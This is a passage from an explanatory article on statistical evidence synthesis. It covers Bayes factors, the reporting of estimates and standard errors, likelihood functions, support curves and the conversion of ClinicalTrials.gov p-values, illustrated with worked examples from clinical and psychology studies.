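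The limited method fails because it combines the studies' test statistics as if every effect had the same direction. If a treatment does nothing, a study's z-value averages zero, but its absolute value averages 0.8. Combining k equally large studies by Stouffer's formula then gives a z of about 0.8 × √k. That is 1.6 for four studies, 2.5 for ten and 5.6 for fifty, so a reviewer with enough studies of a useless treatment will find what looks like overwhelming evidence that it works. With 1,000 participants across ten studies, the method would typically give a Bayes factor of about 1.3 to 1 in favor of no effect, while the full data would give about 25 to 1.

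A second simulation, with up to 50 studies, left out the limited method. Partial information led to larger errors as the number of studies grew, but it still almost always put the evidence in the right broad category, such as "positive" or "strong".

Nikolakopoulos and colleagues also reanalysed 20 trials of exercises from positive psychology, which aim to improve well-being. Sixteen of the 20 Bayes factors favoured no effect, and multiplying all 20 would give roughly 20 billion to 1 for no effect. Combining the t-values first gave the opposite answer:

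| Information used | Bayes factor for an effect |
|---|---|
| Detailed | 372 |
| Partial | 90 |
| Limited | 124 |

The limited method ignored direction, but this had little effect on the result because only two trials had effects in the opposite direction, both with t-values close to zero. The gap between 372 and 90 comes mostly from unbalanced trials. One had 559 people in one group and 63 in the other, which makes it about as informative as a balanced trial of 226 people. A reviewer who knows only the total of 622 gives it nearly twice the weight it should have.

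### Estimates and standard errors

A reader doesn't have to decode an estimate and its standard error. Pawel, Ly and Wagenmakers (2022), in *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals*, apply the usual normal approximation to get the Bayes factor against any tested effect d₀. For an estimate m with standard error s and a normal prior with mean μ and standard deviation τ, it is

BF10 = √( s² / (s² + τ²) ) × exp( ½ × [ (m − d₀)² / s² − (m − μ)² / (s² + τ²) ] )

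If a study reports its estimate m and standard error s, readers can choose the rest of the analysis themselves, including the prior. With m and s from every study, they can also pool the results, fit a random-effects model or apply a selection model.

A 95% confidence interval usually works as well, because its midpoint is the estimate and its width divided by 3.92 is the standard error. For a ratio, such as an odds ratio, the reader takes logarithms first. But rounding can change the apparent strength of the evidence considerably. Pawel and colleagues use the result for the steroid dexamethasone from RECOVERY, the large COVID-19 trial. The effect is a log hazard ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of death rates, so a negative value means fewer deaths. The estimate was −0.19 with a standard error of 0.05, so z is 3.8. The 95% interval, from −0.29 to −0.07, implies an estimate of −0.18 and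 a standard error of 0.056, so z is 3.2. The reported estimate and standard error favour the best-fitting effect over no effect by about 1,400 to 1, while the values calculated from the interval favour it by about 170 to 1. An extra decimal place would remove most of the discrepancy.

Trials with few events should report the number in each group, because the normal approximation fails when events are rare. Suppose a vaccine trial with two equal groups records one infection among the vaccinated and six among the others. The log of the ratio of infection rates is −1.79 with a standard error of 1.08, and the normal approximation then favours that ratio over equal rates by 4 to 1. An exact calculation, based on how seven infections would divide between the groups, gives 7 to 1. If nobody in the vaccinated group had been infected, the log ratio would be minus infinity and would have no usable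 standard error. The counts would still favour a perfect vaccine over a useless one by 64 to 1, because with a useless vaccine all six infections would fall in the unvaccinated group only 1 time in 64.

Very small samples cause a different problem, because the standard error is itself a rough estimate. For example, a study of five patients with a t-value of 2.78 has a two-sided p-value of 0.05. A reader who treats the standard error as exact would calculate that the data favour the best-fitting effect over zero by 47 to 1, but allowing for its uncertainty reduces this to about 15 to 1. Readers can make this correction if the study reports the t-value and the sample size.

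### The proposal to publish likelihood functions

When two numbers are not enough, a study can report the likelihood function. Yudkowsky proposes this in a dialogue between a Bayesian, a working scientist and a confused undergraduate. The Bayesian wants papers to include the raw data and some helpful likelihood functions, but never a posterior probability, because an experimenter can't know all the other evidence and another team could publish a relevant result a week later.

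Posteriors are hard to reuse, as the four teams illustrate. Suppose each team starts with a normal prior around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 and publishes only its posterior, which has a mean of 0.12. A reviewer who pools the four posteriors also gets 0.12, because this counts the prior four times and pulls the estimate towards zero each time. Counting the prior once gives 0.141.

The Bayesian also suggests checking whether the combined data fit even the best hypothesis much worse than would be expected if it were true. Suppose four studies give estimates of 0.30, 0.30, −0.30 and −0.30, each with a standard error of 0.10. The best-fitting common effect is zero. If the true effect were zero in every study, the squared z-values should add up to about 4, but they add up to 36. This check is sound, and for normal estimates it is nearly the same as the Q test for heterogeneity. But deciding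 whether a misfit is too large requires the probability of one at least that large if the hypothesis were true, which is a p-value. A field that switched to likelihoods would still need p-values, or something like them, to test whether its models fit.

There are three practical difficulties with publishing likelihood functions.

**Other unknown quantities.** A study of a treatment's effect usually has to estimate something else too, such as how much patients vary. Statisticians call this a nuisance parameter. To draw a curve for the effect alone, the researcher must remove it, either by using its best-fitting value at each effect size or by averaging over a prior. For the five patients, the first method gives the ratio of 15 to 1. Averaging over a prior that treats all standard deviations as equally probable gives 9 to 1. With 100 patients and p = 0.05, both methods give about 7 to 1, so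 the choice matters most in small studies, where the full function would be most useful.

A likelihood function, like a p-value, depends on a model, and it covers only the hypotheses that its author included. For example, a likelihood curve for every possible bias of a coin does not help a reader who suspects that each toss depends on the one before. Two teams that adjust for different patient characteristics may also be estimating slightly different effects. Reporting a likelihood function therefore does not remove the need for the raw data.

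Readers can multiply likelihood functions only if they concern the same quantity. The positive psychology trials used different questionnaires, so the reviewers divided each difference by the standard deviation of the scores. This puts the results on one scale, but the scale depends on who took part. A 3-point improvement is 0.3 standard deviations in a varied group whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, but 0.6 in a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 5.

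Yudkowsky's scientist objects that researchers know from long use how p-values fail, while the faults of a new system would surprise them. The Bayesian concedes that science has hardly tried likelihoods and would be content to start with psychology alone. The normal approximation makes the risk look smaller, because in most studies of reasonable size the estimate and standard error already determine the likelihood function almost exactly. A journal could therefore get most of the benefit by requiring those two numbers.

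### Curves that cover many hypotheses

Researchers have proposed several curves that serve the same purpose as a likelihood function. The table compares three of them for the pooled estimate of 0.15 (standard error 0.05).

| Tested effect | P-value | Likelihood, as a share of its maximum | Support over a normal H1 with standard deviation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
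| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 3.3 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 3.3 |
| 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The second column is a p-value function, which gives the p-value for every possible effect instead of only for an effect of zero. For each of the four teams, it would show that an effect of 0.30 has the same p-value as no effect.

The last column is a support curve. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (Pawel, 2024) keeps H1 fixed, varies the effect under test and plots the Bayes factor in favour of each tested effect. Effects with a Bayes factor above a chosen level form a support interval. In the example, effects between 0.06 and 0.24 have more support than H1. If H1's standard deviation were 5 instead of 0.2, the interval would run from just below zero to 0.30. When H1 is the same for every tested effect, changing it multiplies every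 height on the curve by the same factor. A reader can therefore divide the heights at two effects to get their likelihood ratio, whatever prior the author chose.

Support intervals are harder to interpret on their own. RECOVERY also tested the drug baricitinib and found a log hazard ratio of −0.14 with a standard error of 0.064. Pawel first bases H1 on eight earlier trials, which had suggested a much larger benefit of about −0.56. The support interval runs from −0.35 to 0.08, and the Bayes factor is about 23 to 1 in favour of no effect over H1. The interval narrows to between −0.22 and −0.06 when H1 is centred on RECOVERY's own estimate. The first interval includes zero only because H1 predicted the result badly.

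A support interval can also remain valid under repeated testing. If H1 is fixed in advance, the interval of effects for which the Bayes factor favoring H1 is at most 20 will include the true effect at least 95% of the time, even if researchers stop whenever they like. For the pooled data, this interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.303, compared with 0.05 to 0.25 for the conventional interval.

A Bayes factor function is the reverse of a support curve. It keeps H0 at zero and varies the effect size that H1 predicts. Datta and colleagues apply it to 20 replications of a study on whether conscientious people persist longer at solving anagrams, with 2,628 participants in total. No replication was decisive alone, but the combined curve was evidence against even small effects. For an H1 centred on a standardised effect of 0.2, which is roughly a correlation of 0.2, it favoured no correlation by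 about 10²⁷ to 1. This calculation lets the correlation differ between sites. If all the sites share one correlation, the pooled estimate is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02, which favours zero over 0.2 by about 10²⁰ to 1. A reader could not calculate the second ratio from the published curve without each replication's correlation and sample size.

### Reusing 71,126 old results

Researchers cannot go back and change how earlier studies reported their results, but they can convert some of them. *Generalized Jeffreys's approximate objective Bayes factor* does this for ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of clinical trials. Its formula extends Jeffreys's approximation to tests of several quantities at once:

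BF01 ≈ √n × exp( −½ × (1 − n^(−1/q)) × Q )

Here q is the number of quantities under test, and Q is the chi-squared value with q degrees of freedom that corresponds to the p-value.

Even this modest requirement excluded many results. The registry usually omits the number of patients who had the event in survival analyses and the full dimensions of the tables behind chi-squared tests, so the researchers dropped both kinds of result. Some registry entries gave "p < 0.05" instead of an exact value, which produced an artificial cluster at exactly 0.05.

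Of the 71,126 results that remained, 30,790 were significant at the 0.05 level:

| Among the 30,790 significant results | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Bayes factor for an effect no higher than 3 | an estimated 35.5% |
| Bayes factor favours no effect | 4,088 |
| Bayes factor favours no effect by more than 3 to 1 | 487 |

The evidence also did not grow stronger from early trials to late ones. P-values were smaller in phase 3, the stage of large trials that usually precedes approval, but this was consistent with the larger samples.

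The paper calls the 4,088 results candidate false positives, mainly because the share of results that are significant at a given alpha but favour the null stays close to alpha, as the share of false positives would. Judging by the registry's numbers, many of them are probably not false positives. A valid test of a true null hypothesis is non-significant 95% of the time. Only 40,336 results were non-significant, so at most about 42,500 of the null hypotheses can have been true, and these would produce about 2,100 false positives. Unless trials reported selectively or used faulty tests, at least about half of the 4,088 should therefore reflect real effects, probably small ones.

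Many of the 4,088 are also close calls. One, a comparison of a 50 mg dose of the migraine drug lasmiditan with a placebo (p = 0.009), has a Bayes factor of 1.06 for no effect, which should leave a reader's odds almost unchanged. The Bayes factor also depends on how the researchers count patients. The paper uses the total number in the trial, while Aust and colleagues would use a quarter of that for two equal groups. This would halve the Bayes factor for no effect, so the lasmiditan result would favour an effect by nearly 2 to 1.

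Converting p-values to Bayes factors can help a reader spot significant results that provide little evidence, especially from large trials. It is less useful for combining trials, because the Bayes factors don't show the direction of the effect and each one starts from a fresh prior. A reviewer who wants to know whether a drug works would still have to get each trial's estimate and standard error from the registry.
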